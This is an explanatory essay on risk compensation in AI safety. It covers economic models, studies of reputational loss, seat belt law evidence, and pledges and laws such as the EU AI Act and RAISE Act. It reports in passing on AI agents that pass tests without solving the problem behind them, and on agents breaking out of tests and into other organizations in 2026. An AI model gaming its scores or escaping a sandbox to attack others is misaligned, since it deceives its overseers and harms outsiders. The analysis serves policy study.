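In the model, each firm gives an agent some computing capacity. The agent pursues both the firm's profit and a score that the owner doesn't value, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It diverts capacity to the score until the loss in profit from diverting more would outweigh the gain in score. When agents everywhere divert more, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, so agents shift some capacity back to useful work, even if no customer notices the diversion.

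But diversion also raises the chance of a *common loss*, an event that destroys part of everyone's output. Such a loss cuts profits but not the agents' scores, so agents that expect one care less about profit and divert more. In one example, where a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, the economy can settle with agents diverting either 3 or 87 per cent of their capacity, depending on what they expect the others to do.

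The same price effect weakens safety measures. If every firm checks its agents more strictly, the agents do more useful work. This raises wages and makes useful work slightly less profitable, so the agents divert more than they would have at the old wage. Pinter's formulas imply that, if the chance of a common loss stays the same, the rise in wages in this example cancels under 2 per cent of the reduction in diversion when diversion is low and about 14 per cent when it is high. Lower diversion also makes a common loss less likely, which encourages useful work and can outweigh the wage effect.

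Pinter's result on investment is more relevant to customers. A firm that buys AI capacity considers its own profit but not the risk its agents add for everyone else. In his one-sector example, firms install about 16 per cent more capacity than is best for people overall, even though every buyer knows exactly how the agents behave. But in a version with two sectors, one of them installs too little.

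Pinter leaves firms' choice between rival AI providers to future work, so his model can't show whether a developer with badly behaved agents would lose customers. His figures are also illustrative. He asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity, but he notes that the exercise largely assumed low diversion.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

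Both models leave open how much a company loses when its product hurts somebody. Economists estimate this from how far a company's shares fall when news of its wrongdoing comes out, beyond what the rest of the market would explain. They subtract the fines and damages and attribute the remainder to reputation, meaning that investors expect customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the company worse terms.

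In most countries, news of a firm's misconduct comes out over years, which makes the damage to its reputation harder to estimate. British financial regulators used to publish a case only once, at the end, together with the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used this to measure the effect more cleanly, starting from the 341 enforcement cases that the regulators announced between January 2001 and January 2011. Penalized firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines they paid, but these losses occurred only when the firms had wronged customers or investors. Share prices didn't react when the victims didn't trade with the firm, as with people harmed by money laundering.

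Studies of other industries mostly agree:

| Who suffered | Loss of reputation |
|---|---|
| Customers or investors of British financial firms | Nearly nine times the fine |
| Investors whom American companies misled with false accounts | Over 7.5 times the legal penalty |
| Outsiders harmed by British financial firms | None found |
| People harmed by American companies' pollution | None found |

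The second row comes from Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*. It may not be good evidence about customers, because the victims were the investors who set the share price. The pollution result comes from Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. They studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to Mirova's *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?*, and shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent on the first press report of an allegation. This was about as much as the legal penalties cost, so polluters lost little beyond those penalties. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the same result, and again found no significant loss of reputation in newer data.

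Armour and colleagues report that earlier, mostly American research, including studies of air disasters and product recalls (Peltzman co-wrote one of the recall studies in 1985), also found that misconduct costs companies a great deal when it hurts customers, suppliers or investors, but little when it hurts outsiders. A larger study of corporate lawsuits found smaller reputational losses overall, perhaps because it included less serious cases. A VoxEU column about the British study concludes that regulators should set much higher penalties for wrongs against outsiders, since the market adds no penalty of its own.

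These results matter for offsetting because they change the developer's share of harm. Suppose fines and damages make a developer pay 5 per cent of the harm it causes. If the victims are customers and lost reputation raises the developer's losses to ten times that amount, its share is 0.5. In the earlier illustration with a capability ceiling of 10, total harm is 37.5, and the developer offsets 17 per cent of the gain when safety work doubles. If the victims are outsiders, its share stays at 0.05, total harm is 48.75, and it offsets about 1 per cent. Like any other increase in the developer's share, customer pressure therefore reduces total harm but increases the percentage of the safety gain that the developer offsets.

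### Customers after the incidents of 2026

Most of the organizations that AI agents broke into in the summer of 2026 were outsiders, not paying customers whose own work had gone wrong. If the pattern from banking and pollution holds for AI, the developers should have lost little business. The available figures fit this. OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising steeply, and Anthropic's record share sale came less than four months after it disclosed break-ins by its own agents.

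However, growing revenue can't settle the question, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the incidents. If a tenth of prospective customers had decided to wait, a company growing this quickly would still have reported a record quarter. The two companies had also paused some of their riskiest work, which may have reassured buyers.

There is reason to expect customers to care more about harm to outsiders in AI than in other industries. A buyer of chemicals learns nothing about their quality from a leak, but an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company might do similar damage inside a customer's network, so a sensible customer should treat the news as information about the product. Attacks by agents would therefore cost developers more than pollution costs manufacturers. This wouldn't apply to harm that people cause deliberately with a system that works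 as its user intended.

### Which harms customers can price

A customer restrains a developer only if it can notice a harm, trace it to the system and lose something by it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about developers, which have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is fake intimate images, where the victims bear psychological and social costs that the price of the product leaves out. Harms from AI differ widely on these counts:

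| Harm | Does the customer notice? | Does the customer bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fails at a task or deletes the customer's files | Usually soon | Yes |
| Flattering but wrong advice | Often late or never | Yes |
| A leak of data about the customer's own clients | Perhaps months later | Partly |
| Fraud or fake intimate images aimed at strangers | Rarely | No |
| An agent attacks another organization | If somebody reports it | Only if it fears for its own systems |
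| A catastrophe | When it happens | Yes, along with everyone else |

For the first row, customers' demand gives developers a strong commercial reason to make agents that don't delete files. Customers will use much of the improvement to give agents more autonomy. This doesn't worry economists much, since the people who take the extra risk also receive the benefit.

But the same improvement can increase the harms further down the table. Suppose each task that the travel agency hands over also causes an average of 20 cents of harm to strangers, for instance because the agent sometimes passes on a traveller's details to a fraudulent website. When mistakes that hurt the agency fall from 10 to 5 per 1,000, the agency hands over 3,000 tasks instead of 2,000, and the harm to strangers rises from $400 to $600. The agency sees only a better product, while the strangers are worse off, like the pedestrians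 in Peltzman's model.

Customers' demand for reliability does least to prevent catastrophes. Customers have no record of past catastrophes by which to judge a developer, and they may not distinguish between developers after one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that customers see the reputation of a company or an industry more easily than the quality of a product, and asks whether a shared reputation could distort how much care developers take against rare, severe events. It compares the problem to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. If a similar accident cost five equally large AI developers $50 billion in sales between them, the one responsible would lose only about $10 billion, and the other four would lose the rest without having taken the risk.

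## Safety measures required by law and those adopted by choice

A law can restrain a developer even when customers' demand doesn't. Peltzman's 1975 study examined laws requiring safety features in cars, and his argument applies to compulsory measures in particular. People already buy the protection they think is worth the money, so a law that requires more gives them more safety than they wanted, and they can trade some of it for speed.

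### Forced and chosen safety

One of the two drivers in the earlier examples of Peltzman's model chose an intensity of 0.5 in an ordinary car and 0.75 in a car twice as safe. On his formula, the safer car raises his satisfaction by 0.156. Driving as before at half the risk accounts for 0.125 of this, and the extra intensity for the other 0.031. Without a law, his choice depends on what the safer car costs, in the same units:

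| Extra cost of the safer car | His choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Buys it | The lower risk alone is worth the cost |
| 0.14 | Buys it | It also lets him drive more intensely |
| 0.20 | Doesn't buy it | The two benefits together are worth less than the cost |

In all three cases, a law puts the driver in the safer car. Once he has paid for it, he drives at 0.75 whatever the price, and the offset share is one half. So in Peltzman's model, the offset is the same whether the driver or the government chose the device. The law matters because it reaches people who would never have bought the device, and because the government wants fewer deaths while the driver wants a better trip.

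People choose safety measures for different reasons. One skier buys an avalanche airbag to be safer on the slopes she already skis, and another buys it because it makes a steeper slope acceptable. The purchases look the same, but the first skier offsets little of the safety gain and the second might offset all of it. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 resemble the second purchase, since the company built them to be able to release the model. A voluntary measure can therefore have a larger offset share than a compulsory one if people adopt it because of what it lets them do.

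### Belt laws and deaths outside cars

American states introduced seat belt laws at different times, starting in December 1984, so researchers can compare the states. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Unlike most earlier studies, it also uses data on how many people wore belts.

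Those figures can be misleading, because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared states with one another, those with higher belt use tended to have more deaths both inside and outside cars. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as offsetting. Cohen and Einav then compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that came from the laws. By this method, deaths in cars fell by 0.13 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in belt use, and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists showed no clear change.

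Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points under primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 under secondary laws, which required another reason for the stop.

One of Cohen and Einav's results does fit Peltzman's theory. In one form of their equation, primary laws were associated with about 9 per cent more deaths outside cars. The rise disappeared in another form, and Cohen and Einav suspect a cause other than careless driving but don't identify it. Even at face value, the rise would cancel only about a fifth of the lives that a 6 per cent fall in deaths inside cars would save, because about 35,000 people a year died in cars and 5,000 outside them.

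This test can't detect offsetting by belted drivers who crash more but hurt only themselves.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia's *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) repeated the study and extended it to 2019, adding 21 states that had moved from a secondary to a primary law. Primary laws cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9 per cent, while the effect of secondary laws depended on the statistical method. Most of their estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars. However, when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed an increase in these deaths after a state strengthened its law.

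The British evidence is less favourable to belt laws. Britain's law took effect everywhere on the same day, so researchers compared vehicles it covered with vehicles it didn't. Vrolix reports that Adams found the covered vehicles harmed more pedestrians and cyclists, that Shannon and Szatmari attributed part of the increase to the distance people drove, and that Dulisse put the increase at 7 to 13 per cent. The American studies are stronger evidence because they cover many laws that started at different times, but they don't rule out an effect of this size in one country.

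### New wearers and habitual wearers

Seat belt laws change the behaviour only of people who didn't already wear belts, and those people drive differently to begin with. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) measured the gaps between cars on a freeway near Detroit. Drivers without belts followed the car in front more closely, and more of them left a gap of a second or less. This may only be because cautious people are more likely to buckle up.

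A better comparison comes from Newfoundland, where a law raised belt use from 16 to 77 per cent of drivers. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed drivers before and after the law and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, where belt use hadn't changed. Most Newfoundland drivers had just started wearing belts, so a strong tendency to compensate should have been visible. The only difference was that Newfoundland drivers became slower on four-lane expressways, relative to those in Nova Scotia.

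In *Compulsory seat belt usage and driver risk taking behaviour*, Evans, Wasielewski and von Buseck also found no sign of compensation. They measured how closely 4,812 drivers followed the car in front in Ontario, which had a belt law, and compared the results with those from Michigan, which had none. Belt use was 51 per cent in Ontario and 14 per cent in Michigan.

Experiments with individual drivers have produced different results. Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, investigated why the Dutch belt law had saved fewer lives than expected. He had habitual non-wearers drive a motorway route twice, once with a belt and once without, while habitual wearers always kept theirs on. According to Vrolix, the non-wearers drove faster when they had to wear a belt. In a follow-up, people who had started wearing belts still drove faster and tended to follow other cars more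 closely.

Vrolix also describes a go-cart experiment by Streff and Geller, in which people who first drove without a belt sped up after putting one on. *Driving safety and safety engineering* reports an experiment of the same design. Drivers who switched to a belt went faster than drivers who didn't switch, but people who wore a belt didn't drive faster than a separate group without one. Its explanation is that a belt makes people feel safer only when they can compare driving with and without it.

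Both kinds of study could be right if new seat-belt wearers speed up a little at first and the feeling of added safety then wears off. Janssen's follow-up counts against this, since his new wearers kept adapting their driving. The effect may also be too small to show up in ordinary traffic, or may depend on taking part in an experiment. In any case, a study of offsetting under an AI law should focus on the companies that the law forced to change. A company that already ran the required tests is like a habitual wearer, so its behaviour after the law reveals little.

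### How a weak rule can lower safety

Legislators also have to decide which companies to regulate. One company trains a general-purpose model, and other firms adapt it for particular jobs, such as screening patients. One reason to regulate the firms that adapt it is that a mistake in medical screening does more damage than one in a grammar checker. However, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule on those firms can make the final product less safe.

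In the model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the specialist firm or for both. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then builds its AI model to some level of safety, and the firm adds more. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

The simplest version assumes that revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product. Suppose that each unit of safety brings in 4, that the companies split the revenue equally, and that adding *x* units of safety costs a company *x*². Each company gets 2 for every unit it adds, so it stops at 1 unit, where the next bit of safety would cost as much as it earns. The table shows what different rules do:

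| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 for the firm's product | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 for the firm's product | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 2.4 for the firm's product | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 for the developer's model, 2.4 for the firm's product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

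A minimum of 1.9 lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.9, because the rule guarantees that the firm will reach 1.9 even if the developer adds no safety. Without the rule, a developer that added none would lose half its revenue, because the firm would add only 1 unit. With the rule, the developer saves its whole cost of 1 and gives up only 0.2 in revenue. A minimum of 2.4 raises safety, but the firm pays for nearly all of it and earns nothing.

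A rule for both companies raises safety and leaves both better off than no rule. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do less than would be best for the pair. Each would do more if it could be sure the other would too. Laufer and colleagues call the rule a commitment device because it provides that assurance.

In a larger example with one developer and three firms, where companies care about performance as well as safety, a minimum safety standard for the firms alone lowered safety in two of the three products. A minimum for the developer alone raised safety slightly in all three. Combining the two kept this gain and raised the safety of the least safe product.

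The weak rule backfires only if the developer was already doing safety work that it can withdraw. This is crowding out in the opposite direction from Tsoy's model, where firms cut their own training because the provider does more. The range of rules that backfire also depends on how the companies share revenue. With a fixed equal split, a minimum for the firm backfires if it is set between 1.5 and 2. In the full model, the companies bargain over the split after learning of the rule. If they choose the split that maximizes the product of their earnings, a common assumption in economics, the range in this example shrinks to roughly 1.87 to 2.

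A more serious limitation is the assumption that revenue rises with safety, which means the companies gain from a rule that makes them do more. That assumption fits an agent that deletes its customers' files. If the harm falls on strangers, customers won't pay for the extra safety, and a rule covering both companies would cost them money. The companies would then have reason to offset the added safety wherever the rule allowed it.

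### Pledges with penalties

Companies sometimes promise safety measures that no law requires. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares such promises with penalties for everyone who takes risks. Its game resembles the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Two teams race for a prize, and a team that ignores safety moves faster but may lose everything.

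Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the prize is 100, and level teams share it. If small earnings along the way don't matter, the expected payoffs, adjusted for how quickly the race ends, are:

| Chance that an unsafe winner loses everything | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 each | 67.5 each | 135 |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 |

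At any chance between 33 and 67 per cent, including 60, both teams would do better if both were safe, but each gains by ignoring safety. Between 67 and 78 per cent, a team no longer gains by ignoring safety against a safe rival, but a safe team still gets nothing against an unsafe one, so teams that are unsure of each other tend to stay unsafe. Above 78 per cent, teams tend to become safe without any rule. Below 33 per cent, teams do better if they ignore safety, so a penalty for all unsafe behaviour makes them worse off. A regulator would have to know the true danger to decide when to penalize, and early in a technology's life it usually doesn't.

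Han and colleagues instead let the teams choose whether to pledge safety. The pledge counts only if both teams make it, and only a team that then breaks it is penalised, so teams that refuse to pledge can race freely. In one scenario, the penalty cuts the offending team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which lets the honest team overtake it. In simulations where teams copy whatever strategy earns most, pledges backed by penalties make unsafe behaviour rarer than penalties alone do when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. They also avoid most of the harm that penalties alone do when that chance is low.

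The claim that racing is sometimes better is based only on what the racers earn. A 10 per cent chance of a disaster that also kills other people could be far too high. If so, a scheme that lets reckless teams opt out would be a poor substitute for a law. The result also depends on a real penalty for breaking the pledge.

### What the AI rules fix and what they leave open

A company can respond to a rule by changing what the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a developer has 40 safety engineers on testing, 30 on monitoring and 30 on security, and each prevents 1 unit of harm a year. A law then requires 60 people on testing. If the developer hires 20 more, harm falls by 20. If it moves 20 from monitoring and security, harm doesn't change, and the offset share is 1. If the developer already ran the most useful tests, so that each extra tester prevents only half a unit, moving the 20 engineers raises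 harm by 10, and the offset share is 2. A law that also required 120 safety engineers in total would prevent the developer from meeting the testing requirement at the expense of monitoring and security, but the developer could still release sooner or give its system more autonomy.

The rules for AI developers differ in how much they fix:

| Rule | What it fixes | What the developer still decides |
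|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, protection against theft | Speed, and capability as long as it manages the risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publication of a safety plan, incident reports | What the plan requires, speed, capability, autonomy |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The standards for certification by a private body | Whether to seek certification, speed, autonomy |
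| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, staff who check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Speed, capability, autonomy |

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of each model, so a more dangerous model should need more protection. This makes the law more like a limit on harm than a seat belt requirement. But the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk, so how strict the limit is depends on how officials apply it. A better safeguard could also allow a developer to release a stronger model within the law, as in the earlier example of a company with two models and a limit of 10 units of harm.

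The Act will also impose separate duties on firms that build and use AI systems for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants. Europe is therefore moving toward rules for both AI models and their uses, the combination that works best in Laufer and colleagues' model. Rules that cover only hospitals or lenders, and not the underlying AI model, could backfire.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it mostly lets them decide how safe to be. Because the law forces little extra safety on them, Peltzman's argument predicts little extra risk-taking in response. Incident reports may even make developers more careful, because the reports reveal danger without adding protection.

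SB 813 comes closest to a measure that companies would adopt because of what it lets them do. In the bill's original form, state-approved private bodies would certify AI systems, and certification would help a developer defend against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. In the earlier illustration, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes and doubles its safety work from 2 to 4 cuts harm from 25 to 18.75, an offset share of 0.5. If certification also halved the share of the harm the developer pays for, the developer would expand further and harm would fall only to 21.9, an offset share of 0.75. The bill could still be worthwhile if developers would not otherwise do the extra safety work.

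Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it lacks the feature that makes pledges work in Han and colleagues' model. The accord's text suggests that governments might later turn the four measures into law. Even then, each company could choose its speed, which is why the accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

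A company's board has a reason to stop if an audit finds a danger, and a reason to go ahead with a release it was unsure about if the audit finds nothing.

### Signs of offsetting by December 2026

These rules have had little time to change what companies do. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the accord is about ten weeks old. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after signing, but it had begun delaying the model before the accord, so the accord probably caused neither the delay nor the release. Anthropic, by contrast, postponed training its next model. Neither case suggests that a company took more risk because a rule had made its systems safer.

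A clear sign of risk compensation would be a company citing its audit or its compliance with the EU's rules as the reason for releasing something it had held back. Without such a statement, researchers could copy the Newfoundland study and compare developers that a law covers with developers that it doesn't. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that threshold could divide the two groups. But developers choose how much computing power to use, so some may stay under the threshold to avoid the duties, and the leading companies are all above it.
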